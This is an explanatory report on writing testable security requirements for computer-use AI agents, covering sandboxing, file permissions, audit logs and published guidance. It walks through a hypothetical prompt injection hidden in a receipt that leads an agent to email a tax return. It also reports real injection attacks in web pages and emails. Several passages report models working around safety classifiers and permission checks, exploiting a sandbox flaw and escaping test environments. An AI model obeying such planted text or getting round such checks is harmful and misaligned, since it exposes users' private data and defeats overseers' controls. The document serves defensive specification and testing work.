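# Security specifications for AI agents that operate computers: sandboxing, file access and audit logs

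## Computer-use agents and the attacks they face

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a desktop and its applications by reading the screen or files and issuing clicks, keystrokes and commands. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, the agent opens the browser, spreadsheet and terminal itself. It mostly uses the same windows and menus as people do, so it can work with programs that nobody has adapted for it. Anthropic started the field with a beta programme in 2024. Perplexity followed in February 2026 with an agent that works on a virtual computer, and OpenAI added computer use to its GPT-6 Astra model in September, when Fortune (2026) judged that the idea was still not mainstream.

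A security specification for these agents is a published list of requirements, each worded so that a tester can tell whether a product meets it. Drafting one first requires understanding how the agent works and what it can access.

In this hypothetical example, a self-employed designer keeps her receipts as PDF files in a folder on her laptop. At the end of the quarter, she asks an agent to read the forty receipts, enter the date, supplier and amount of each one in a spreadsheet, and email the spreadsheet to her accountant. One receipt, from a supplier she has used once, contains instructions for the agent in text she cannot see when she opens the file.

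### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent cannot touch a computer. It takes in text and images and puts out text. A program around it, the agent loop, sends context to the model, receives its chosen action, carries it out and returns the result. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a threat analysis from Microsoft, divide each turn of the loop into five stages. In the receipts task the first turn runs as follows:

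1. Perception: the loop takes a screenshot of the open folder, or reads the list of file names directly.
2. Context integration: it joins this observation to the designer's request, the record of earlier steps and anything the agent has stored about her from previous sessions.
3. Reasoning: the model works out a next step, here opening the first receipt.
4. Action: the model puts out a command, such as a double click at a given point on the screen, and an orchestrator (ordinary software outside the model) performs it.
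5. Feedback: the receipt opens, the loop captures the new screen, and the cycle starts again.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write the loop as an algorithm. Let M be the list of messages that the model reads. It begins as M = [p_s, p_u], where p_s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, with tool descriptions and stored memory) and p_u is the user's request. At each step the loop computes x = LLM(M) and appends x to M. If x is a request to use a tool, the loop runs the tool and appends the result to M too. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps. By the end of the receipts task, M holds the developer's instructions, the designer's request and the text of forty documents that other people wrote, all in one sequence. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source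 agents, OpenClaw and three similar systems, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single context.

Working through a screen adds two difficulties. First, a click is harder to inspect than a tool call. A call to "send email" names the action, the recipient and the attachment, so software can check it before it goes through. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, point out that the effect of a click depends entirely on the element under the cursor, which may be an application's own toolbar or a button that an attacker controls. Second, Jones and colleagues observe that agents generally plan from a screenshot and act on it later without looking again, so the window can change before the click.

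### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is the access an agent inherits by running under a user's account, whether or not the task needs it. It is the norm because desktop operating systems mostly attach permissions to the account. A program the user starts can read nearly everything the user can, and the system does not recognize individual tasks, so it cannot give them narrower permissions. Jones and colleagues treat it as typical for an agent to work in a session where the user is already logged in to their accounts, with no new login between tasks and no detailed rules on what the user has delegated.

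Convenience also leads people to run agents on their everyday machines. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for copying a live desktop so that an agent can work on a disposable branch, and it begins with the alternatives people have today. A cloud workspace keeps the agent off the user's machine, but she must move her files and application state to a provider. A second computer contains the damage, but it costs money and lacks the work in progress that made the agent useful. Running the agent on the everyday machine avoids these problems but exposes what such machines commonly hold: browser cookies that keep accounts open, keys for logging in to servers, access tokens, private documents, and connections to internal services.

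Huang and colleagues measured how much of this access desktop tasks use. They took tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in browsers, office programs, media players and developer tools, and recorded which files a research agent called Agent S3 opened and which system calls it made. (A system call is a program's request to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection.) For comparison, they also recorded people doing the same tasks. The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Both the agent and the people used about a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than the machine exposed.

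The file half of this result is more useful for a specification than the system-call half. A quarter of 400 is still around a hundred system calls, and any program that reads documents and sends email needs the ones for opening files and connections. Limiting the agent's system calls would therefore not by itself keep the designer's tax return on her laptop, but limiting the files it can open would. The measurement covers only what the agent touched in particular benchmark tasks, so it cannot serve as a finished list of permissions. Huang and colleagues built permission profiles from recordings of people at work and found the recordings incomplete, because agents also use scripts and automation tools that people do not use directly. Installing software and changing system settings fitted the profiles so poorly that the researchers set those tasks aside for a separate policy.

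Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the receipts task, that means reading one folder, writing one spreadsheet and sending one message to one address. A sandbox, the usual means of applying the rule, is an environment in which software outside the model limits the files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Enforcing the limits outside the model is important because an instruction in the system prompt, such as "read only the receipts folder", joins the message list with everything else, and, as Pirch and colleagues note, later text in the context can override it.

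### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where the agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives through a page, file or tool result, and direct when it arrives through the user. In a post on securing its Atlas browser, OpenAI describes the effect as hijacking the agent to follow the attacker's intent instead of the user's, and calls the problem an open challenge.

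The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers could fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents separately from the command so that the database never treats them as part of it. A language model has no such division between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. The post calls the model an "inherently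 confusable deputy". In security theory, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access for them. The post recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of such attacks, and not using models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Developers try to supply the missing division by wrapping each passage in tags that mark it as system text, user text, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to give some of these priority over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally identify text by its tags. They trained classifiers on models' internal activations using identical passages in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then put user tags around an entire conversation with an open-weight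 model, the classifiers still gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In these experiments, the wording of a passage, which an attacker controls, affected how the model identified it more than the developer's tags did.

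The newest models resist attacks much better than this might suggest. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

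These gains are real, but they don't show that the risk is zero. If the 129 scenarios were independent draws from one population of attacks, seeing no successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. Attackers also don't choose at random, since they can see what failed and try something else. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested 50 cases in which an agent read a web forum and then worked on the operating system. Fixed, handwritten injections succeeded in 4% of cases against Opus 4.8 and in none against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With up to ten attempts per case and attacks revised after each failure, the rates rose to 24% for Opus and 28% for Gemini. Both models have successors, which may well have lower rates under the same test.

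An attack's success also depends on the interface the agent uses and the route the attack takes. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and even with safeguards the breach rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct injections against GPT-5.6 succeeded, but a larger share of those that came through tools and outside content did. A good score in a chat window or code editor is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will resist attacks when it operates a desktop.

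### The threat model

A threat model defines what a system must protect, against whom, and what the attacker can and cannot do. A specification needs a written threat model because, without one, two testers can assume different attackers and reach opposite verdicts on the same product, with no way to settle which is right.

The designer's tax return and saved passwords must stay private, the figures in her spreadsheet must stay correct, and her documents must still exist when the agent has finished. Security engineers call these properties confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Xiong and colleagues chose test cases from all three. A desktop agent's power to act in the user's name, through every account she is logged in to, also needs protection, as does its stored memory, which will shape later sessions.

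Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, says harm can come from the user, the model or an outsider. Users may intend harm, or they may carelessly approve a destructive command they do not understand.

The model may also do damage that nobody asked for. More capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives recent examples. Monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and occasionally launching subagents with the checks switched off. An outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, which the company rated as low severity. The cases found by monitoring made up fewer than 0.01% of completions and served the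 user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but a limit on file access has failed whatever the reason for crossing it, and even rare behaviour will occur regularly in a product with millions of users.

Outside attackers need to put text in front of the model, and they have many ways to do it. The screen gives them the broadest access because it shows web pages, messages and advertisements written by anyone. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one per 78,000 addresses. An agent browsing at random would rarely encounter one, but an attacker who wants a particular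 company's data will put the text where that company's agents are likely to look.

In the receipts example, the attack arrives through a document. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only software extracting the text would find. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. The trial was small, and the hidden request was harmless and close to the assigned task, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would hand over a tax return. It does show that text invisible to the user can change what an agent does.

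A tool's results can contain instructions even when the tool is sound. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file into the model's context.

Configuration files are easier to overlook, because agents often read them at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on its coding agent that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file that defined a command, and the agent ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making the agent wait for the user's answer before reading such files. In *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported an attack through AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents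 look for in a project.

Attackers can also go through the user. Anthropic's testers, for example, phished an employee into launching an agent with a malicious prompt. *BraveGuard* (2026) also identifies stored memory, third-party skills (packaged instructions that extend an agent) and tool descriptions as entry points. Malicious text in memory is a particular problem because the agent reloads it in every session. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several stages of a task, so that no single passage has to make the agent deviate obviously from that task. *Conartist* (2026) calls this method multi-step prompt injection.

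Jones and colleagues sorted the resulting failures into seven classes:

- deceptive interfaces that make the agent click on something other than what it appears to be
- execution of an attacker's code through a chain of steps that each look harmless
- exposure of the model's intermediate reasoning
- evasion of the points where a person should confirm an action
- indirect prompt injection
- confusion between the agent's identity and the user's
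- harmful content, such as repeated misinformation or inferences about private matters

Most of their detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked in a browser. In one test they asked it to open a blog and summarise the latest post. It clicked the only visible button, which triggered a simulated payment on another site under the user's login. In downstream logs, this looked the same as a click by the user. The incident falls under four of the seven classes, which shows how much they overlap. Jones and colleagues trace the classes to common design gaps. Agents kept no record of where an input came from, did not check that a button did what it appeared to do, and had weak controls on memory and delegated authority. They found the same classes of failure in other agents inside Microsoft, and OpenAI has since introduced mitigations in Operator. Case studies show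 that a failure can happen but not how often, so the list works best as a check on coverage. It is also an uneven basis for requirements, because a sandbox can block unauthorised code but cannot check whether a summary is true.

A threat model must also limit what the attacker can do, or no product could pass. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who controls content but cannot alter the model's weights or break into the agent platform. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who has no direct access to the user's machine but knows the agent's source code and default settings, including where it keeps its files. Assuming this knowledge is sensible for any widely distributed product, since an attacker can install a copy and inspect it.

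There is more disagreement about how far to trust the model. Pirch and colleagues treat it as completely untrusted, comparing it to the user of an operating system, who can be tricked without the system's protections failing. Anthropic counts training and classifiers as strong defences, but concludes that they can never be fully effective and that limits in the environment should come first. The two positions differ little in practice. A requirement that holds only while the model behaves well fails once an attacker makes the model misbehave. A specification should therefore assume that an attacker may succeed in doing so, and treat the model's own resistance as making this less frequent.

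The assumption has a drawback that a drafter should admit. Jones and colleagues object that sandboxing does little against injection unless it also stops the agent from acting on what it reads, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They are right about actions inside the permitted area, since an agent that is allowed to edit the spreadsheet can enter false amounts in it. Enforced restrictions limit how far the damage spreads, and the remaining exposure depends on how much access the task requires.

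### The attack on the receipts task

Suppose the hidden text in the twenty-third receipt states that the accountant also needs last year's tax return and that a copy of the message should go to a second address. The loop extracts the PDF's text and appends it to the message list, which now contains one request from the designer and another from a stranger. The model has no reliable way to distinguish them. It may well ignore the stranger's request, as current models usually do in tests. If it follows that request, its next output is a command to search the Documents folder for the tax return. The operating system allows the search because the agent runs under the designer's account.

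The agent then reads the other seventeen receipts and fills in the spreadsheet correctly. It opens the mail program, where the designer is already signed in, addresses a message to the accountant, adds the second address and attaches both files. So far the tax return has not gone to anyone outside, except for anything the loop has sent to the model's provider if the model runs remotely. The agent's next action is to click Send, which emails the tax return.

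Very little in this sequence would look wrong from outside. The account had permission to read the file, and the mail program sent an ordinary message. Anthropic notes that after a poisoned tool result, too, the log shows a successful, authorised call. The accountant has received the spreadsheet, so the designer has no reason to check. Xiong and colleagues reflect this in their scoring, counting an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task.

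Criminals have already tried a similar attack. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, sent mostly to financial controllers. The emails put the usual pressure on the human reader, with invoices for around $88,000, a discount about to expire and a forged chain of earlier replies. They also contained invisible instructions aimed at agents that read or act on email.

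Under least privilege, the agent in the example went beyond its task three times, when it read outside the receipts folder, attached a second file and added a recipient. An enforced limit at any of these points would have kept the tax return on the laptop, however the model interpreted the receipt.

### Specifications, principles, guidelines and product features

Much of the published advice on agents concerns these limits, but most of it sets no test that a product could fail. A principle states a general aim but not how to achieve it. A guideline recommends a practice, which a developer may follow in part or adapt. A product feature is something the software can do, but its existence doesn't show that it is switched on, covers every route, or works. Anthropic's account of its own agents contains all three, and the table shows an example of each next to a constructed requirement for the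 receipts task.

| Form | Example | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent | Nothing definite, since people can disagree about what counts as a match |
| Guideline | Try an unreviewed remote tool on fake data first | Whether the developer did so, but not whether the product is safe |
| Product feature | Folders can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion | That the setting exists |
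| Requirement | When the user has granted one folder, any attempt by the agent or a program it starts to open a personal file elsewhere must fail, and the log must record the attempt | Pass or fail |

The requirement specifies a starting condition, an action and a result that the tester can observe. It does not mention the model's intentions or its ability to recognise an attack. Because the threat model assumes that an attacker may take control of the model, the tester can check the requirement without a successful injection, by replacing the model with a short script that issues the forbidden commands through the agent loop and seeing whether the file opens.

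## Published security requirements and how testable they are

About a dozen published texts from Microsoft, national cyber agencies, standards bodies, regulators and the European Union can help someone write a specification for computer-use agents. None is a ready-made list of pass-or-fail requirements for an agent on a desktop, but some contain sentences that are nearly testable, which a drafter can turn into requirements with fairly little work. Most of the texts are voluntary, several exist only as drafts or plans, and the one statute among them imposes its logging duties only on certain uses of AI, such as recruitment.

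### Who issued the texts, and whom they bind

Microsoft published principles for agents on Windows on 16 October 2025, when it announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs and works on local files. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists four principles: agents have their own accounts, start with limited privileges, carry a signature from a trusted source, and process data only for clearly defined purposes. A support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), revised up to 5 December 2025, lists six, adding containment, supervision and a tamper-evident audit log but omitting the signature. Anyone who cites "Microsoft's principles" in a contract therefore needs to specify which list they mean.

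Microsoft described the original four requirements as a condition for using the new agent features in Windows. It can enforce the signature requirement by revoking an agent's certificate and blocking the agent. The condition doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't use these features and runs as an ordinary program under the user's account, as the designer's receipts agent did.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the broadest government text. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on 1 May. The law firm Mayer Brown, in its summary *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls it the first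 Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. The guidance is non-binding and addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that design, build, deploy or run agents. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit that many products on sale today already exceed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several relevant projects, most of them unfinished. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January and closed on 9 March. NIST asked how developers could constrain an agent's environment, undo unwanted actions and monitor the agent's activity, and how mature each method was. The request sets no requirements, but its questions are useful for checking that a draft specification covers topics that are easy to forget, such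 as rollback.

In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026), NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead". Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands of work: voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry will write, open protocols, and research into agent identity and security evaluation.

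The NIST project closest to a specification is a control overlay for single agents. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), and adapts them to one kind of system. Many controls leave a value for each organisation to choose, such as how long to keep audit records, and an overlay can set that value for a whole class of products. US federal agencies already apply the catalogue to their own systems, so an agent overlay could also influence vendors through government purchasing.

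NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, one of them for a single agent. In early December 2026 the single-agent overlay was still only a proposal, and the one outline NIST had posted, in January, was for predictive AI. "Super Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to switch to the new term, and NIST renamed the project in October.

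On 9 November, NIST also released a draft taxonomy of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes corresponding mitigations. NIST (2026) says that the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes an index so that people can refer to them precisely. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. A specification can use the index to state exactly which attacks a tester must try, but it should cite the version because the final text may differ.

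NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written in October with CISA and the National Security Agency, includes access and network rules. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the practices followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped from test environments and broke into outside organisations. The rules assume that the operator has a security team, so a drafter has to restate them for a product that someone installs at home.

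OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has two relevant lists, and the Five Eyes agencies refer to both. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 names classes of risk, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. Like NIST's taxonomy, it helps in choosing what to test. The older Application Security Verification Standard consists of checks for web applications, each worded as something to verify and assigned to one of three levels. Its format is the best model here for a drafter, but its checks don't cover an agent that controls a mouse. A separate OWASP project applies the format to AI.

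The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only statute among these texts. Its logging duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, either because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because they are safety components of regulated products. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The duties would not apply to the receipts agent but would normally apply to an agent that ranks job applicants. The original text applied them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A drafter should check the amended Act before writing a date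 into a contract.

Two other texts address organisations more than products. A framework from the US bank regulator, OCC (2026), guides examiners in evaluating how banks use AI. It covers human control, testing and auditability, and includes an illustrative scheme for sorting agents into risk tiers. A vendor would encounter it through questions from banks. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI, asking organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data and to define when a person must approve an action.

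### Isolation and network access

The texts that discuss isolation all call for it, but they rarely specify which boundary must hold. Microsoft's support page states that agents' actions "must be able to be contained". A vendor could claim to meet this with a virtual machine, a separate account or even a stop button. The October 2025 principle of distinct agent accounts is easier to test, since a tester can look up which account each of the agent's processes runs under, but the protection a separate account gives depends on what that account can open.

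ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend segmentation to limit the damage from a failure, and separate domains for high-risk agents. Neither recommendation specifies a file, process or network that the agent must be unable to reach. They also recommend isolating agents into enclaves "with no write access to logs". A tester can check this by running a script inside the agent's environment that tries to overwrite and delete log entries. The product fails if either attempt works.

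The October practices contain two network rules, and the second is easier to test. The first is to limit an agent's access through a strict allowlist "where possible". A vendor whose agent browses the web can say that an allowlist isn't possible, which leaves a tester no grounds to fail the product. The second is to route any required network access through a monitored gateway, with no exceptions. A tester can try to open a direct connection from inside the environment, by domain name and by IP address, and fail the product if any traffic bypasses the gateway. But the rule doesn't specify what the gateway must block, so a gateway that sent a user's tax return to a stranger would pass as long as it logged the transfer.

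The Five Eyes agencies recommend human approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Requiring approval for egress is reasonable for a server that rarely contacts the outside world, but an agent that browses makes dozens of connections to load a single page. A desktop specification would therefore have to narrow the rule, perhaps to destinations the user has not approved before.

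### Files and permissions

File access gets the least attention, although limiting it would remove much of an agent's needless access. Microsoft describes which folders an agent can open, but as product settings rather than principles. The Five Eyes guidance comes closest, with a scenario in which an organisation gives a patching agent broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. The agencies' remedies concern privileges in general, so a drafter has to work out the specific rules for folders.

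Much has been published on permissions, nearly all of it based on least privilege. Under the October practices, operators should limit access to what is "necessary to perform intended tasks". A tester can't measure necessity, and a vendor can nearly always argue that some extra folder might have been needed. The requirement would be testable if it replaced "necessary" with "granted" and required the product to record the grant before work starts. Testers could then test the agent against that record.

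Microsoft's principles set a firmer limit by barring an agent from having more permissions than the user who started it, including administrative rights. A tester can compare the two sets of permissions and fail a product that gives the agent more. However, the limit is far too loose for the threat in the receipts example. It still allows an agent ambient authority over everything the designer can access, and the agent that emailed her tax return never exceeded her rights.

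Another goal on the support page is too strict if read literally: "Users approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken." A specification that copied this wording would require an agent to ask the user about every click. Almost every agent would fail, including Microsoft's own, which had an "Allow Always" setting for folders in the December 2025 preview.

Several of the Five Eyes recommendations need only a test and a definition or two:

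- Designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and the agent does not. The tester has a script declare that an action needs no approval, and checks that the prompt still appears.
- Agents cannot modify their own privileges. The tester's script tries to edit the permission settings, both through the settings window and through the files behind it.
- The system checks authorisation at every request. The agencies warn that a check made only at start-up leaves a stale "allow" decision for an attacker to exploit. The tester withdraws a permission halfway through a task and repeats an action that worked a minute earlier.
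- Requests to delete logs wait for a person. The tester issues one and checks that the records survive until someone approves it.

Other items in the same guidance are harder to test. For example, the agencies suggest reputation and trust scores for agents without saying what the scores should measure or what should happen at a given score. They also want prior approval for all "high impact" actions, but two careful testers could disagree about which actions qualify.

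### Logs

The list on Microsoft's support page says that agents "must be able to produce logs outlining their activities" and that Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". Microsoft's four principles of October 2025 don't mention logs. A product with logging switched off satisfies the first clause, because it can still produce them. The word "outlining" leaves open whether the log must name the files that the agent opened. The tamper-evident log matters most after an attack, but the list uses "should" for it rather than "must".

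On the same page, Microsoft sets a goal that is easier to test, that all of an agent's actions be observable and distinguishable from the user's. One tester and the agent could each send an email from the same machine, and a second tester who sees only the log would then have to identify who sent each one. OpenAI's Operator would have failed this test in the trial by Jones and colleagues, where the logs showed the agent's click as if the user had made it.

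The Five Eyes agencies ask for much more: logs of tool use and its results in human-readable form, of changes in identity and privileges, of memory interactions, and of the agent's internal reasoning. They acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, from which it is hard to extract anything useful. They advise saving storage "without losing critical information", which helps a drafter only after someone has decided which information is critical. A testable requirement has to list the events and fields to log, because a tester can't fail a system against a requirement that only says "comprehensive".

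Microsoft expects agents to produce logs, which seems to conflict with the agencies' requirement that agents have no write access to them. The requirements are compatible if the agent's environment can submit entries to an external recorder but cannot change or remove any entries stored there. A specification should define these permissions explicitly. Otherwise, testers will disagree on whether to pass a product whose agent can add log entries but not delete them.

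Under the AI Act, a tester has two clear grounds for failing a high-risk system. Either it doesn't log events automatically, or its logs are deleted before six months have passed. The Act's logging article lists the purposes of the records, including identifying risks and monitoring systems after sale, but doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. More detailed US guidance may follow, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, includes monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

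### The texts compared

The last column of the table applies to the published wording as it stands, before a drafter adds definitions or tests.

| Text | Audience and force | Isolation, network and files | Permissions | Logs | Could a tester fail a product on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Windows principles, October to December 2025 | Developers; a condition for using Windows agent features | Separate account; actions containable | Least privilege; never more than the user has | Tamper-evident log, as a "should" | Yes, for a shared account, a missing signature or rights above the user's |
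| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | Organisations that build or run agents; voluntary | Segmentation; no write access to logs; little on files | Least privilege; approval for high-impact actions | Broad coverage, few defined fields | On a few sentences, such as the one on write access to logs |
| NIST, request for information, January 2026 | Developers, deployers and researchers; an invitation to comment | Questions | Questions | Questions | No |
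| NIST, standards initiative, February 2026 | Industry; voluntary guidelines planned | None yet | Research on agent identity | None yet | No |
| NIST, single-agent overlay | A proposed use case, with no outline posted | None yet | None yet | None yet | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, then deployers; voluntary | Allowlist "where possible"; monitored gateway | Access limited to what tasks need | Gateway traffic monitored | Yes, for traffic that bypasses the gateway |
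| Hamin and co-authors, draft taxonomy, November 2026 | People who design, test or govern AI systems; informs other standards | Attacks and mitigations | Attacks and mitigations | Attacks and mitigations | No, but a test can cite its attack classes |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Developers and security teams; voluntary | Classes of risk | Classes of risk | Classes of risk | No |
| OWASP verification standard | Web developers and testers; voluntary | Checks on file handling | Checks on authorisation | Checks on security logging | Yes, for the web application parts of a product |
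| EU AI Act, logging duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems; law | Not covered | Not covered | Automatic records, kept for six months | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| OCC, 2026 | Bank examiners | Cybersecurity component | Human control; risk tiers | Documentation and auditability | No, because examiners assess the bank |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents; voluntary | Limits on tools and data | Defined approval points | Monitoring | No |

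Texts marked "no" in that column can still be useful. A tester can take attacks for a test plan from the taxonomy and the OWASP Top 10, and a drafter can use the request for information to see what is missing. But a buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim that a product "follows" any of these texts, because none of them states what would count as a failure.

### Rewriting one principle as a requirement

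Microsoft's fourth principle on the support page includes the sentence "Authorized agent privileges should be granular, specific and time bound." Few security engineers would disagree, but testers can't check whether an agent complies because the sentence doesn't define how narrow privileges must be or how soon they must expire. Access to a folder is granular compared with access to a whole disk but not compared with access to a single file, and a privilege that lasts a year is still time bound.

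The Five Eyes guidance contains a more precise version of the same idea, in an appendix on prerequisites. It tells organisations to limit entitlements to the "exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". This suggests a structure for the record of a grant. Each grant g can be written as

g = (r, o, s, e)

where r is a resource, o an operation such as reading or writing, s the start time and e the end time. Let G be the set of grants recorded for the current task. The agent's program also needs fonts, libraries and other system files in order to run, so let B be a published baseline of resources and operations, none of which involves the user's personal files. At time t, the environment may allow operation o on resource r only if (r, o) is in B or G contains a grant (r, o, s, e) with s ≤ t < e. Every other attempt must fail. Without B, no product could pass, and a tester would have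 to decide case by case which violations to forgive.

In words, the requirement for files could read:

> Before a task starts, the product records each file privilege as one named file or folder, one operation, and an end time no more than 60 minutes ahead. While the task runs, any attempt by the agent or a program it started to use a personal file must fail unless a current privilege covers that use. A privilege ends at its end time, when the task ends, or when the user withdraws it, whichever comes first. Access under that privilege must then stop within five seconds, even through files already open or programs still running.

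The last sentence is there because many operating systems check permission when a program opens a file and not at each later read. A program that already has the file open can keep reading it after the permission is revoked, so a product could remove the grant from its settings page on time and still expose the file's contents.

For the receipts task, the tester installs the product with its default settings and puts a decoy tax return in the Documents folder. A shortcut in the receipts folder points to the decoy. The tester then grants permission to read the receipts folder and to read and write the spreadsheet, replaces the model with a script, and runs these steps:

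1. Read a receipt and add a row to the spreadsheet. Both must work, or a product that blocked everything would pass.
2. Overwrite a receipt, then open the tax return directly. Both must fail.
3. Open the tax return through the shortcut, and again through a macro in the spreadsheet. Both must fail.
4. Start a background program that holds a receipt open, end the task, wait five seconds and read from the open file. The read must fail.
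5. Repeat step 4, first with the user withdrawing the privilege and then with a one-minute privilege running out.
6. Start an unrelated task without access to the receipts, and try to read one. The attempt must fail.

The product passes if, in all 300 automated runs, both operations in step 1 succeed and every forbidden operation fails. The test is repeated because timing faults in steps 4 and 5 may show up only occasionally. If the runs are independent, 300 passes rule out, at 95% confidence, a fault that occurs in more than 1% of runs, while ten passes would not rule out a fault that occurs in a quarter of them.

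Testing file access with a script, without the model, gives a result that doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded. This avoids a problem that ASD's ACSC and its partners raise about evaluating agents. They warn that existing methods may be sensitive to minor changes in meaning and may vary by scenario, leaving gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

The figures of 60 minutes and five seconds are a drafter's choices, since none of the texts above gives one. A shorter period gives a hijacked agent less time to act but interrupts long tasks with renewal requests. A permanent "always allow" setting for personal folders would fail the requirement whatever the figure.

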